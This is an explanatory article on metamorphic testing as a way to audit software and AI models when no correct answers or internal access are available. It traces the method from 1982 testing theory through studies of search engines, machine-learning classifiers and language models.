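# Metamorphic testing for auditing AI models without correct answers or access to weights

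## Checking a model without correct answers or access to its weights

Metamorphic testing finds faults in software by comparing a program's outputs on related inputs. The tester does not need to know the correct output for any single input, only how the correct outputs for several inputs must relate to one another. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the method in 1998 to test the kind of program that Elaine Weyuker had called "non-testable" in 1982. Researchers have since applied it to machine learning models, including large language models.

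Metamorphic testing is of particular interest to external auditors, who are independent of a model's developer and evaluate the model against a stated claim or standard. For many of the questions worth asking, nobody has a list of correct answers to compare with the model's. Auditors can also often only send inputs to the model and read its outputs.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether a system's output for a given input is correct, such as a table of known results, a formal specification, or a person who judges the output. Barr, Harman and colleagues also define an ideal oracle in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, the "ground truth", which always gives the right verdict, but they concede that nobody can know it except in the most trivial cases.

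The oracle problem is the situation in which no test oracle exists or using one would take too much time or money. When no specification or automatic check is available, the last resort is for a person to inspect the outputs by hand. At two minutes per answer, checking a million answers would take one person more than 33,000 hours, or roughly seventeen years of full-time work.

*From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) argues that language models are so sensitive to phrasing, and their failures sometimes so sparse, that confidence in a model often requires testing it on millions of inputs. The natural oracle, or way to judge whether each output is right, is labelled data. People mark each input with its correct output beforehand, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, and any mismatch counts as a failure. Developers who train a model from scratch for one task need such labels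 anyway, but a firm that builds on someone else's general-purpose model doesn't need them for training, so it usually has none for testing.

The problem is severe when answers are open-ended, because there is no single correct output to record as a label. Many different summaries of the same contract would be acceptable, and two competent lawyers might disagree about whether some others are. In *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add that the same prompt can produce different replies, even at settings meant to remove chance. The requirements are also loose, since a developer may want a model to be "helpful" or "unbiased", and both words are hard to turn into an exact check.

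### What a paying customer can see

Black-box access is the ability to send inputs to a model and read its outputs without seeing its weights, internal activations or training data. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Activations are the intermediate values the model computes while producing a particular answer. Anyone who pays to use a model through an API, the interface that outside software uses to send requests to a hosted system, has black-box access.

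Grey-box access adds a partial view of a model's internals and white-box access adds a full one, but writers on auditing define these categories differently. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, class token probabilities as grey-box. (A token is a word or fragment of a word, and its probability is the chance the model assigned to producing it at that point.) In their scheme, black-box access can include the model's raw written reasoning, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) classes reasoning as grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that deploys another firm's model has grey-box access because it holds the logs and prompts, although it sees none of the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How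 Much?*, number the levels of access in their experiments, with output alone at level 0, token probabilities at level 1, and then the model's internal layers one by one. An auditor who reports only "black-box access" therefore tells the reader little about what was visible.

In late 2026, customers of the leading AI developers can count on seeing a model's text but little else. Token probabilities would help auditors compare answers, since a model may answer "yes" to two versions of a question while the probability of that "yes" drops from 95% to 55%. But in *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI instructs API customers to remove any request for token probabilities when the model reasons before answering, and they cannot turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra. The same instruction covers temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, so auditors cannot lower it to make Astra's replies more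 repeatable. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* why newer Gemini models had also stopped returning probabilities, and the reply was that this was intended for all 3.X models.

Customers get at most a summary of a model's reasoning. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's API documentation, a separate model writes the summary, and customers using the newer Claude models have to request it. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and supplies summaries on request, though it reports how many reasoning tokens the model used. Google offers "synthesized versions" of the model's raw thoughts. Auditors may find hints in these summaries but should not treat them as a record of how the model reached its answer.

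The auditor cannot see the model's weights, activations or training data, but may know the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message. Customers who call a model directly can write their own, but someone testing a finished product, such as a bank's chatbot, has to work with a prompt that somebody else wrote and need not reveal. Charnock and colleagues list the system prompt among the things a developer might disclose to evaluators, along with details of the filters that screen inputs and outputs. Without those details, the auditor is testing the whole service and cannot tell whether a refusal came from the model, its instructions or a filter.

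Outside auditors get only the access a developer chooses to give them, often just the API, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Some researchers argue that API access is too little for a rigorous audit. How much access matters seems to depend on the task. Goyal and colleagues simulated audits of small classifiers and found that the number of queries and the auditor's computing power mattered more than access for estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. But access to the internals was decisive for catching a developer who had reported the model's response to a different input.

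### How a metamorphic relation works

A metamorphic relation ("relation" for short) is a statement that if several inputs are related in one way, their correct outputs must be related in another. Write f for the system under test and x₁, …, xₙ for two or more inputs. The relation then requires that

R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)).

R_in is the relation among the inputs, R_out is the relation among the outputs, and the arrow means "implies". The metamorphic relation has to come from knowledge of the task, such as a theorem, a law or the developer's own claim about the model, not from observing the model's behavior.

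To run a test, the tester chooses a source input, changes it in a defined way to make a follow-up input, runs the system on both, and checks whether the two outputs satisfy R_out. Some relations need more than two inputs. The follow-up input can also depend on the source output, which *MR-Scout* (2023) includes in its definition. For example, a tester can feed a sorting program's output back into it and check that the list comes back unchanged.

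A program that computes sines can be tested with the identity sin(π − x) = sin x, which holds for every angle x in radians. Here R_in is x₂ = π − x₁ and R_out is f(x₂) = f(x₁). The tester picks 1.2 as the source input and subtracts it from π to get the follow-up input, about 1.941593. If the program returns 0.932039 for the first and 0.932139 for the second, the outputs differ by 0.0001. A practical test allows a small tolerance for rounding, but this gap is far too wide for a program that prints six decimals. Because both inputs have the same sine, the tester can tell that at least one output is off by 0.00005 or more without knowing the correct value.

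Suppose a hosted model receives a loan applicant's details and returns a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for safer borrowers. Nobody can state the right score for a given person, and even a later default would not settle whether a score of 71 should have been 66. But most lenders would accept that the score should not fall when only the applicant's income rises. The auditor submits an application with an income of €40,000 and gets 71, then changes the income to €45,000 and gets 64. R_in holds because only the income differs and it is higher in the second application, but R_out, which is f(x₂) ≥ f(x₁), fails because 64 is less than 71.

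A violation is a set of related inputs whose outputs break the relation. If the relation is valid, a violation proves that at least one of the outputs is wrong. Let g(x) be the correct output for input x. A valid relation holds for g, so if f matched g on every input in the set, its outputs would satisfy R_out. They do not, so f differs from g on at least one of those inputs.

The proof does not show whether the 71 is too high, the 64 is too low, or both are wrong. More queries can narrow it down. Suppose incomes of €35,000 and €50,000 score 70 and 73, making the series 70, 71, 64, 73. Changing only the 71 cannot repair the series, because the new score would have to be at least 70 and at most 64. Raising the 64 to 72 would repair it. The 64 is therefore more likely to be wrong, but only if we assume the model made a single mistake. If the 70 and 71 are both wrong, the correct scores could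 be 60, 62, 64 and 73, which also satisfy the relation.

A program or model can pass a metamorphic test and still be wrong. A program that returned 0 for every angle would pass the sine test, and a model that gave every applicant 50 would pass the income test. In Barr and colleagues' terms, a valid relation is a complete oracle because it accepts all correct behaviour, but it is not a sound one because it also accepts some incorrect behaviour.

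All of this depends on the relation holding for the correct answers. *Bug or not Bug?* (2023) also requires this before a violation can be said to reveal a fault. The income relation would fail for a subsidised loan with an income ceiling, where a raise can rightly lower the applicant's score. The test would then raise a false alarm, meaning a reported violation that a human check finds is not a fault in the model. The auditor can avoid this by narrowing R_in to pairs in which both incomes are below the ceiling.

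Testing language models takes more care because a question may have several acceptable answers. If an auditor asks whether a tenant may sublet a flat and then rewords the question, two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, so the metamorphic relation should compare the verdicts and ignore the wording of the replies. A model's verdict can also vary by chance. If it answers "yes" to one wording and "no" to the other, one of the verdicts is wrong, but the rewording may not have caused the difference. The auditor has to send the original question several times to learn how often the verdict changes when the wording stays the same.

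Testers don't need labels, so they can apply one relation to as many source inputs as the query limit allows. They usually summarize the results with the violation rate (Terragni's "failure rate"), which is the number of violations divided by the number of related input sets tested. If 1,000 pairs of loan applications produce 30 violations, the rate is 3%. This is easy to misread as an error rate. If the relation is valid and no application appears in two pairs, 30 violations imply at least 30 wrong scores among 2,000, or 1.5%. The true share could be far higher, since a pair can pass with both scores wrong. If the tester makes ten follow-up inputs from each source input, one wrong source score can produce ten violations, so the number of violations is no longer a lower bound on the number of wrong scores.

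### Invariance and directional relations

The sine test uses an invariance relation, which requires the output to stay the same after the change. The income test uses a directional relation, which requires the output to move in a stated direction, or at least not in the opposite one.

The choice between an invariance relation and a directional relation depends on the form of the output as well as on the change to the input. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sentences as positive, neutral or negative. Replacing "The movie is good" with "The movie is excellent" should not change the label, so an invariance relation applies. If the model instead returned a positivity score from 0 to 100, the score might correctly rise, so the tester would need a directional relation.

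Directional relations that require only that a score not fall accept a wide range of results. If the source score is 71, the income test accepts any follow-up score from 71 to 100. A tester could require the score to rise, but then every applicant who already had 100 would cause a false alarm.

### How relation tests differ from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers, scored by the share that the model gets right. Unlike a relation test, it measures accuracy, but only on questions that somebody has already answered. Terragni objects that these questions rarely match the setting in which people use the model. An auditor can combine the two methods by taking source inputs from a benchmark. The auditor then knows whether the source answer was right and can infer more about the follow-up answer from a violation.

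In red teaming, testers search for inputs that make a model behave in harmful or forbidden ways. They need to recognise a bad output, which is feasible for working malware but much harder for a rejected loan application. The rejection may look reasonable until the auditor compares it with the approval of an applicant who is identical except for a lower income.

An auditor could also put the same question to a second model and look for disagreement. Barr and colleagues call an independently produced program used in this way a pseudo-oracle. When the two models disagree, however, the second model may be the one that is wrong, and the developer under audit can argue this. When a valid metamorphic relation is violated, every wrong answer came from the audited system. Two models trained on much the same text may also make the same mistake, which the comparison would miss.

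## 1982 to 2014: testing programs whose correct output is unknown

In *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), Elaine Weyuker called programs with the oracle problem "non-testable." People often write such programs because they don't know the answer, as when an engineer needs to compute the stresses in a new bridge design. Other non-testable programs produce so much output that nobody could check it all.

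Weyuker's main remedy was the pseudo-oracle, a second program that someone else writes from the same specification. It can be slow and crude because testers use it only to check the first program, but someone still has to write it. John Knight and Nancy Leveson also reported in 1986 that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. When writing a second program would take too much work, a tester can use simple inputs with known answers or check whether the output looks plausible. Neither method helps much if the program fails only on the complicated inputs it was written for.

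Manuel Blum proposed another remedy in the late 1980s, the program checker. This is a small program that checks the main program's output on each input, in everyday use as well as in testing, without working out the answer again. Blum required the checker to run faster than the program it checks, so it can't always give a definite result. For example, a checker for a sorting program can confirm in one pass that the items are in order, but it must also confirm that they are the same items that went in. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, note that checking a sorted list with certainty takes on the order of n log n steps for n items, as long as a good sorting program needs. A faster, randomized check can show only that the output is probably correct.

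### Follow-up tests from answers that look right

Testers called a test "successful" if it revealed no error, and then usually did nothing more with it. Chen and two colleagues considered this a waste. They proposed assuming that the program still had a bug and using the apparently correct output to design the next test. They presented this mainly as a way of choosing test inputs. The missing oracle was one of several motivations, although they singled it out in their conclusion as particularly interesting.

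One of their examples is a program that looks up a key in a sorted list by binary search. It compares the key with the middle entry, discards the half that cannot contain the key, and repeats. If the key is absent, it returns −1. The list is 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, in positions 1 to 7. When the key is larger than the middle entry, the search should continue from the next position, but a bug makes it continue from one position later.

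A search for 25 starts at position 4, which holds 15, and should continue in positions 5 to 7. The program skips position 5 and searches only positions 6 and 7. The middle of that range, rounded down, is position 6, which holds 25, so the program returns the correct answer despite this error. Chen and colleagues then search for the neighboring entries, 18 and 40. If 25 is in position 6, these searches must return 5 and 7.

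| Key | Entries examined | What happens next | Returned | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 15, 25 | Key found | 6 | 6 |
| 18 | 15, 25 | Program looks left of position 6, but has already skipped position 5 | −1 | 5 |
| 40 | 15, 25 | Program jumps from position 6 to position 8, past the end | −1 | 7 |

The same program finds 4, 6, 15 and 25 but misses 10, 18 and 40, so a tester who tried one key at random would more likely than not see a correct answer. If that key was 6, 15 or 25, searching for its neighbours as well exposes the bug. This also works for 4, which has no left neighbour, because the paper's rules substitute 10, the entry just left of the middle of the list.

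Finding the shortest path through a large network illustrates the oracle problem better than binary search does. When binary search finds the key, the result is easy to check, because anyone can look at position 6 and see 25 there. With a shortest path, a tester can easily confirm that the proposed route exists, but not that no other route is shorter. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x.

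The program in this example keeps a table of the shortest distance found so far from the start to each place. It repeatedly visits the nearest unvisited place and calculates the distances to the others through it, until it reaches the destination. A correct program replaces a distance in the table only if the new one is shorter, but the faulty program always replaces it. On the paper's sample network, the faulty program returned a distance of 34 from c to a. A search from a to c and searches over the two parts of the route, from c to b and from b to a, exposed the error.

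Suppose the road from town A to town B is 2 km long, the road from B to C is 5 km, and the road from A to C is 4 km. To find the distance from A to C, the program starts at A, where the table gives 2 for B and 4 for C. It visits B first because B is nearer, calculates 2 + 5 = 7 for the route to C through B, overwrites the 4 with the 7, and returns 7 km. When the endpoints are reversed, the program starts at C, where the table gives 4 for A and 5 for B. The nearest town is A, which is the destination, so the program returns 4 km. The two distances differ, which violates the relation.

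Follow-up tests can also reveal a bug when the source answer is known to be correct. Chen and colleagues describe a faulty program that correctly solves three linear equations. A program checker that substituted the solution back into the equations would accept the output. But when the second and third equations were swapped, which cannot change the solution, the program reported that no solution existed.

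### Necessary but not sufficient

The relation can hold despite the bug, as it does if the road from B to C is shortened to 3 km. Starting from A, the program visits B first and overwrites the correct 4 with 2 + 3 = 5. Starting from C, it also visits B first and overwrites the 4 with 3 + 2 = 5. Both searches return 5 km, although the direct road is 4 km long.

A correct program must return equal distances in both directions, but some incorrect programs do too. The same is true of almost any relation a tester would use.

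Chen and colleagues also propose a relation that can catch what the previous one missed. The tester chooses a place on the returned route and searches for each part of the route separately. The two distances must add up to the original one. In the example, the program returned the route A–B–C with a length of 5 km. It correctly returns 2 km for A to B. For B to C, it visits A first and overwrites the correct distance of 3 km with 2 + 4 = 6 km. The parts add up to 8 km instead of 5, which exposes the bug.

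### A relation with a proved guarantee

Testers can rarely say how much passing a relation test proves. One exception is the linearity test that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed in their work on program checking. A function f is linear if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of inputs x and y. The tester picks a pair at random and checks whether the equation holds.

Dana Moshkovitz's 2016 lecture on the test, published by MIT OpenCourseWare, proves a guarantee for functions that turn a string of n bits into a single bit, with addition modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). Call f "δ-far from linear" if every linear function differs from it on more than a fraction δ of all inputs. A single trial then finds a violation with probability at least

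min(2/9, δ/2).

If δ is 0.1, each trial has at least a 5% chance of finding a violation, so 90 independent trials will find one with a probability above 99%. That takes 270 queries, regardless of input length. In *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues raised the lower bound on that chance to δ in this binary setting, which cuts the number of trials to 44.

The proof constructs a linear function from the outputs of f. If f were linear, f(y) + f(x − y) would equal f(x) for every y, so the proof counts each of these sums as a vote for the value at x. Let g(x) be the value with the most votes. Wherever f(x) differs from g(x), at least half the votes differ from f(x), so the probability of a violation is at least half the share of inputs on which f and g differ. If that probability is below 2/9, more than two thirds of the votes at every x agree with g(x).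 For any x and y, some single random choice then gives majority votes at x, y and x + y, because each vote is in the minority less than a third of the time. Combining these votes gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), so g is linear. Therefore, either the probability of a violation is at least 2/9, or f differs from the linear function g on more than a fraction δ of inputs and the probability is at least δ/2.

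The guarantee holds only if the tester draws x and y independently, with every possible input equally likely, and can add any two inputs to get another valid input. The function must also always return the same output for the same input. Even then, the guarantee applies to the function as a whole, not to any particular input. A function that departs from linearity on one input in a million will pass almost every trial.

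A function can also be far from linear and still have a low violation rate. The lecture's example is a function that rounds its input to the nearest multiple of 3 in arithmetic modulo 9, where the numbers wrap around from 8 to 0. It disagrees with every linear function on at least two thirds of inputs, yet only two ninths of the random pairs produce a violation. Bellare and colleagues cite an example by Coppersmith to show that 2/9 cannot be improved for such general number systems.

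Passing the test shows that f is probably close to some linear function, but it does not identify which of the 2ⁿ linear functions on n bits it is (*Analysis of Boolean Functions*, 2012). The same problem arises with whole numbers. Suppose a program should triple its input but doubles it instead. For 4 and 7 it returns 8 and 14, which add up to 22, and for 11 it also returns 22. The program is wrong on every input except 0, but no pair of inputs can produce a violation, because 2x + 2y = 2(x + y). *A Self-Tester for Linear Functions over the Integers with an Elementary Proof* (Devadas and Rubinfeld, 2014) analyses linearity testing for whole numbers of limited length, again with a number of queries that does not depend on how many possible inputs there are. The doubling program would pass this test too, because it is linear.

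Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld closed this gap with a second relation, which Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, calls the neighbor test. For tripling, it requires f(z + 1) = f(z) + 3. The doubling program fails this everywhere because its output rises by only 2. The neighbor test is not enough by itself either, since a program that computes 3x + 7 would pass it. That program fails the linearity test, because f(x) + f(y) includes the 7 twice and f(x + y) includes it once. Only 3x satisfies both relations on every input. However, the tester had to take the 3 from the specification, because the program's outputs could not reveal that it was supposed to triple its input.

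### How close a few relations came to an oracle

Most programs have no such theorem, so researchers have to measure the value of a set of relations. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014) did this in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, using five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines. T. Y. Chen, who helped propose the method in 1998, was a co-author. The programs found the nearest neighbours of a data point, simplified a finite automaton (a machine with a fixed set of states), packed items into several knapsacks, multiplied matrices that were mostly zeros, and covered a set with a selection of its subsets. A tool made 4,733 faulty copies of the programs, each with one small change to the code, such as a different arithmetic operator.

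The testers were computer science and software engineering students who had never used metamorphic testing. After three hours of training they worked alone, with 90 minutes to think of relations for each program. Together they produced 99 distinct valid relations and 11 invalid ones. The trainers read and discarded the invalid ones, usually in less than a minute each.

When the researchers tested the original programs against the relations, they found two real faults in the knapsack program and one in the matrix program. They corrected these before making the faulty copies for the experiment.

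Liu and colleagues then compared the relations with two other ways of judging about 1,000 test runs. The weaker one noticed a fault only if the program crashed. The stronger one used the corrected program as an oracle and compared every output with the right answer. They scored a set of relations as

(faults found by relations − faults found by crashes) / (faults found by the oracle − faults found by crashes).

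A score of 0 means the relations detected no more faults than crashes alone would have revealed, and 1 means they detected as many as the oracle.

| Program | Faulty copies | Valid relations | Score with all relations | Average number of relations for a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 698 | 16 | 0.96 | 5 |
| Finite automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 1.03 | 4 |
| Knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 1.02 | 4 |
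| Sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Set cover | 258 | 18 | 1.00 | 6 |

Scores above 1 occurred because some follow-up inputs happened to trigger faults that the random inputs given to the oracle had missed, not because relations are better than knowing the right answers.

Of the 99 relations, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own, but 14 scored below 0.1. In 30 of the 51 cases in which a student worked on a program, that student's relations alone reached 0.9. Every team of four to seven students reached at least 0.95 when the researchers pooled its relations.

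### Why different relations matter

The groups of relations that found the fewest faults tended to contain relations about the same property of the program, as one would expect. Two relations that each catch 60% of faults will together catch 84% if their misses are independent, but still only 60% if they always catch the same faults.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea by asking four people experienced in metamorphic testing to sort the relations into groups of similar ones. The four disagreed considerably, dividing the 16 relations for the nearest-neighbour program into 4 to 10 groups. The researchers then compared sets that took no more than one relation from any group with randomly chosen sets of the same size. In 14 of the 20 combinations of assessor and program, the diverse sets found significantly more faults on average and gave significantly more consistent results. With all four assessors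 taken together, consistency improved for all five programs, but the average number of faults found did not rise significantly for the nearest-neighbour and knapsack programs.

This is reasonable support for choosing diverse relations, but the paper somewhat overstates it. The paper concludes that three to six "diverse" relations were enough to match an oracle, but those averages came from arbitrary selections of relations, not from the sets chosen for diversity, and they refer to a score of 0.9. The paper also reports significance tests for the benefit of diversity, but not how many extra faults the diverse sets found.

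The paper suggests why so few relations might be enough. A programmer's mistake usually produces a function similar to the intended one, such as a polynomial with a wrong coefficient. Two different polynomials can agree at only a few points, so checking almost any handful of inputs will distinguish them. But this reasoning applies when outputs are compared with correct values, which a relation test doesn't do. The doubling program differs from the tripling program at every input except 0, yet it satisfies the linearity relation at every input. Relations need to rule out different errors, and adding source inputs cannot make up for a property that no relation covers.

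### What carries over to learned models

The advice to use relations about different properties should carry over to learned models, but the figure of three to six relations should not. Liu and colleagues chose small programs with clear specifications, and acknowledged that more complicated systems might need more relations. Their programs were also deterministic and their relations exact, so a program that broke a valid relation even once was faulty. A language model's answers can vary by chance, and a relation such as "rewording a question should not change the answer" has exceptions when the rewording slightly alters the meaning.

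The experiment also excluded false alarms. The trainers had removed the invalid relations, and the corrected programs satisfied all the remaining ones, so any violation in a faulty copy had to come from the seeded fault. An auditor of a learned model has no corrected version to compare it with, and so cannot calculate Liu and colleagues' score, which requires knowing how many faults an oracle would have found. To measure what share of a language model's wrong answers pass a relation test, researchers later had to use questions whose answers they already knew.

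Seeded faults also poorly represent the errors in a learned model. Changing an operator in a 200-line program tends to make many outputs inconsistent with one another. A model that has learned something false from its training data may repeat it under every rewording, much as the doubling program returns 2x for every x. Testing an invariance relation will then not reveal the error.

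## 2008 to 2020: relations for search engines and learned models

Around 2008, researchers began applying metamorphic testing to online services such as Google's search engine and to programs that learn from data. Liu and colleagues' students could work out relations from a clear specification, but someone outside Google who wants to test its search engine has only a search box and a few help pages. For programs that learn from data, no specification lists the correct outputs.

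### Search engines tested from outside

Nobody outside a search company can count the pages in its index that contain a given word. But adding a word to a Google query should never produce more results, because, according to Google's help page, the search engine returned only pages that included all the search terms. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues used relations of this kind in *Automated functional testing of online search services* (2012) to test Google, Yahoo! and Microsoft's Live Search. On Google, "leakless dearer" gave about 59 results, and adding the word "negative" raised the number to about 169. On Live Search, "GLIF" gave 11,783 results, but "GLIF OR 5Y4W" gave none.

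The testers then looked for innocent explanations. The index might have changed between the two Google searches, so they immediately repeated the test and saw the same anomaly. The first page of results gives only an estimate of the total, so they went to the last page, where the count was 58 for the two-word search and 165 for the three-word search. Of the 165 web pages, 119 were missing from the two-word results, although any page with all three words must contain the first two.

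Google might also have been hiding pages below some relevance threshold, and the third word might have lifted more pages above it. Zhou and colleagues replied that such a threshold would cause frequent violations, but they found very few when they added a second word to a one-word query. This result makes a threshold unlikely but doesn't rule it out. They also admitted that the two searches might have reached servers with different databases. In either case, they argued, the service had not worked as described on its help page. An outsider can establish this failure without knowing its cause.

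The main experiment used three relations. Adding a required word (AND) or excluding a word (EXCLUDE) should not increase the result count, and allowing an alternative word (OR) should not reduce it. The keywords came from a dictionary, random three-character strings and lists of popular queries, and each combination of engine, relation and keyword type had 200 pairs of searches. To allow for estimated counts, the experiment compared the lower of the first-page and last-page counts for the narrower query with the higher of the two for the broader one.

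| Engine | AND | OR | EXCLUDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0% | 0–11% | 4.5–15.5% |
| Live Search | 0–1.5% | 5–15% | 14–37.5% |
| Yahoo! | 0% | 0–0.5% | 0.5–6% |

The ranges are the lowest and highest violation rates across the three types of keyword. With dictionary words, Live Search broke the EXCLUDE relation in 37.5% of tests and Google in 4.5%. With popular queries, Live Search did slightly better than Google, at 14% against 15.5%. An auditor's choice of source inputs could therefore have determined which engine looked better.

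Many of the anomalies had disappeared by the time the paper was finished, but the testers found new ones every time they ran their tool on new inputs. Microsoft replaced Live Search with Bing in 2009, so the figures are only of historical interest, but hosted systems can still change during an audit.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how the engines ranked results. They searched for a word, picked out the first 20 plain-text files, and then repeated the search with a command that restricts results to such files. They argued that the two lists should be identical, both because the engines described the command as a filter and because users would want this however the engines worked internally. They measured how many files the lists had in common and how far each file had moved, rather than recording a simple pass or fail.

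The second defence appeals to what users want rather than what the developer promised. Zhou, Xiang and Chen (2016) extended the approach to Google, Bing, Chinese Bing and Baidu in *Metamorphic testing for software quality assessment*. The testing could be automated, and Xiang (2024) reports sending more than 50 million queries to the four engines.

### When the tester has misunderstood the system

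A relation based on a user's expectations may fail because the user was wrong about the system. In *Metamorphic Relations for Enhancing System Understanding and Use*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues made learning from such relations a separate method, which they called metamorphic exploration. The user guesses a relation, tries it, and learns something about the system whether or not there is a bug.

In one example, a student asks Google for "American inventors" and then repeats the query in Chinese, expecting a similar list. Thomas Edison comes first on the Chinese list but is not among the first five on the English one. This may not be a fault, since Google never promised the same list in every language, but the student learns that the language of the query affects the results. In another example, a user asks Bing to translate the Chinese for "I love to eat apples" and gets "I love to eat". Translating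 this back into Chinese shows that the word "apples" is missing. This was a fault in Microsoft's translation software, and it lasted for more than a week in October 2017.

The largest of their studies tested 65 shopping, property, pharmacy and car sales websites by sorting the same search results by price in ascending and then descending order. The second list should be the exact reverse of the first, but only five sites passed this test.

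Some of the failures look like bugs. Amazon reported 160 results for "women dress" in ascending order and 851,077 in descending order, ten times in a row. Others were design decisions. Walmart found 223,534 products for "women" but displayed only the first 1,000 in either order. A shopper could therefore never see the 221,534 in the middle and might mistake the last item displayed for the most expensive one. Shoppers who know this can search within a price range instead.

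The pass rate is low largely because the relation is strict. It requires items with the same price to appear in reverse order, and 59 of the 65 sites failed this requirement, though few shoppers would mind. Without it, about two fifths of the sites would have passed. Walmart would fail any reasonable version of the relation because it hides most of its stock.

### Testing the code that learns

A learning program uses examples with known labels to produce a model that predicts labels for new examples. The program may contain a bug, or it may work correctly and still produce a poor model because the examples were too few or misleading. Early work on metamorphic testing of machine learning was about finding bugs in the program. Murphy, Kaiser and Arias, in *An Approach to Software Testing of Machine Learning Applications*, stated that they were testing only whether the software implemented an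 algorithm correctly, not whether the algorithm learns well.

Murphy and colleagues tested software meant to rank devices by how likely they were to fail. One component was SVM-Light, an implementation of support vector machines, which separate classes of examples by finding the widest gap between them. In theory, the order of the training examples makes no difference. But when the researchers shuffled them, SVM-Light produced different models in two of three configurations, and the models ranked the same devices differently. A researcher who knew the program explained that it works through the data in pieces and stops when further improvement becomes small. The program departed from the theory because its developers had given up some accuracy for speed, not because of a coding error.

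Murphy, Kaiser and two colleagues then classified such relations in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing* (2008). They identified six kinds of change to the input: adding a constant to the numbers, multiplying them by a constant, shuffling the data, reversing its order, adding an element and removing one. *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications* (Murphy, 2008) describes how they used these relations to test PAYL without its source code. PAYL learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alert when something differs. By altering recorded traffic, they found one case in which PAYL raised the wrong type of alert and another in which it raised none.

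The fullest early study is *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010), which tested two classifiers in Weka, a popular open-source package. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example by a vote among the k training examples most similar to it. Naive Bayes estimates how common each attribute value is within each class and picks the class that makes the new example most probable.

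For each test, they generated a random training set and one unlabelled example, trained the classifier and recorded its prediction. They then changed the data, trained it again and compared the two predictions. Before running any tests, they examined whether each of their eleven relations had to hold for a correct implementation. These are five of the eleven:

| Change | Expected prediction | Must hold for nearest neighbours? | Must hold for naive Bayes? |
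|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the attributes | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Swap the names of the classes | Swapped in the same way | No | Yes |
| Add an attribute that carries no information | Same | Yes | Yes |
| Add the example to the training set with its predicted label | Same | Yes | Not proved |
| Remove a class that was not predicted | Same | No | Yes |

Removing a class from the training set can change a nearest-neighbour prediction even when the program is correct. Suppose the seven nearest examples are three As, two Bs and two Cs, so the prediction is A. If the tester removes every C, the next two nearest examples join the vote. If both are Bs, B wins four to three. Swapping the names of classes can also change the prediction in a tie, because Weka picks whichever tied class comes first.

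Xie and colleagues looked for defects with the relations that must hold, and used the others to find behaviour that might surprise a user. Weka's nearest-neighbour classifier broke only relations of the second kind, but its naive Bayes classifier also broke several that should have held. One cause was that Weka rounded each number to a multiple of the average gap between values, so changing the scale of an attribute could change the prediction.

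Another was that Weka added one to the count of every class. With eight training examples and six possible classes, a class with no examples received a probability of 1/14, or about 7%, and Weka sometimes predicted a class that did not appear in the training data. Xie and colleagues called this a defect, but it is a common statistical technique known as Laplace smoothing. Whether it is wrong here depends on which version of naive Bayes Weka was supposed to implement.

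### Faulty code with good results

Developers usually judge a classifier by cross-validation. They train it on part of the labelled data, count its errors on the rest, and repeat this with different splits. Xie and colleagues showed that faulty code can do well on this test. They made small random changes to Weka's code and kept the versions that still ran. The relations caught 19 of the 24 faulty versions of nearest neighbours and 20 of the 26 faulty versions of naive Bayes. Seven of the 11 they missed could not have been caught, because nothing in the tests could expose the altered code.

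The nearest-neighbour program should add up the squared differences between two examples over all their attributes. In one faulty version, an altered line overwrote the total each time, so only the last attribute counted. On simulated data with clear differences between the classes, the cross-validation error rate rose from 0.06% to 1.55%, which would still satisfy most developers, but the program broke six relations. Adding an uninformative attribute changed its prediction in 27% of tests, because the new attribute came last and became the only one that counted. Five of the faulty naive Bayes versions also broke relations, although their cross-validation error matched the original's to two decimal places.

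In the opposite case from the same experiment, the five classes in the data did not differ at all, and the original programs were wrong about 80% of the time, no better than guessing. The errors occurred because the data contained nothing to learn, not because the code was faulty. The relations cannot detect this problem, since a useless model can satisfy them too.

*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) continued the search for implementation bugs, applying the method to software that recognises images. But all these tests of learning code require the tester to change the training data and retrain the model, which someone with only black-box access to a finished model cannot do. An outside auditor therefore needs a relation about the model's answers to new inputs.

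### Cameras and laser sensors

Metamorphic testing suited self-driving vehicles because engineers can't record the correct action for every road, but they can alter a scene in ways that shouldn't change how the vehicle behaves. In a 2017 study that Zhou and colleagues describe, researchers at a Fraunhofer institute rotated the entire simulated world around an autonomous drone. The drone should have flown the same way whether it was heading north or south, but in some scenarios it flew straight into an obstacle.

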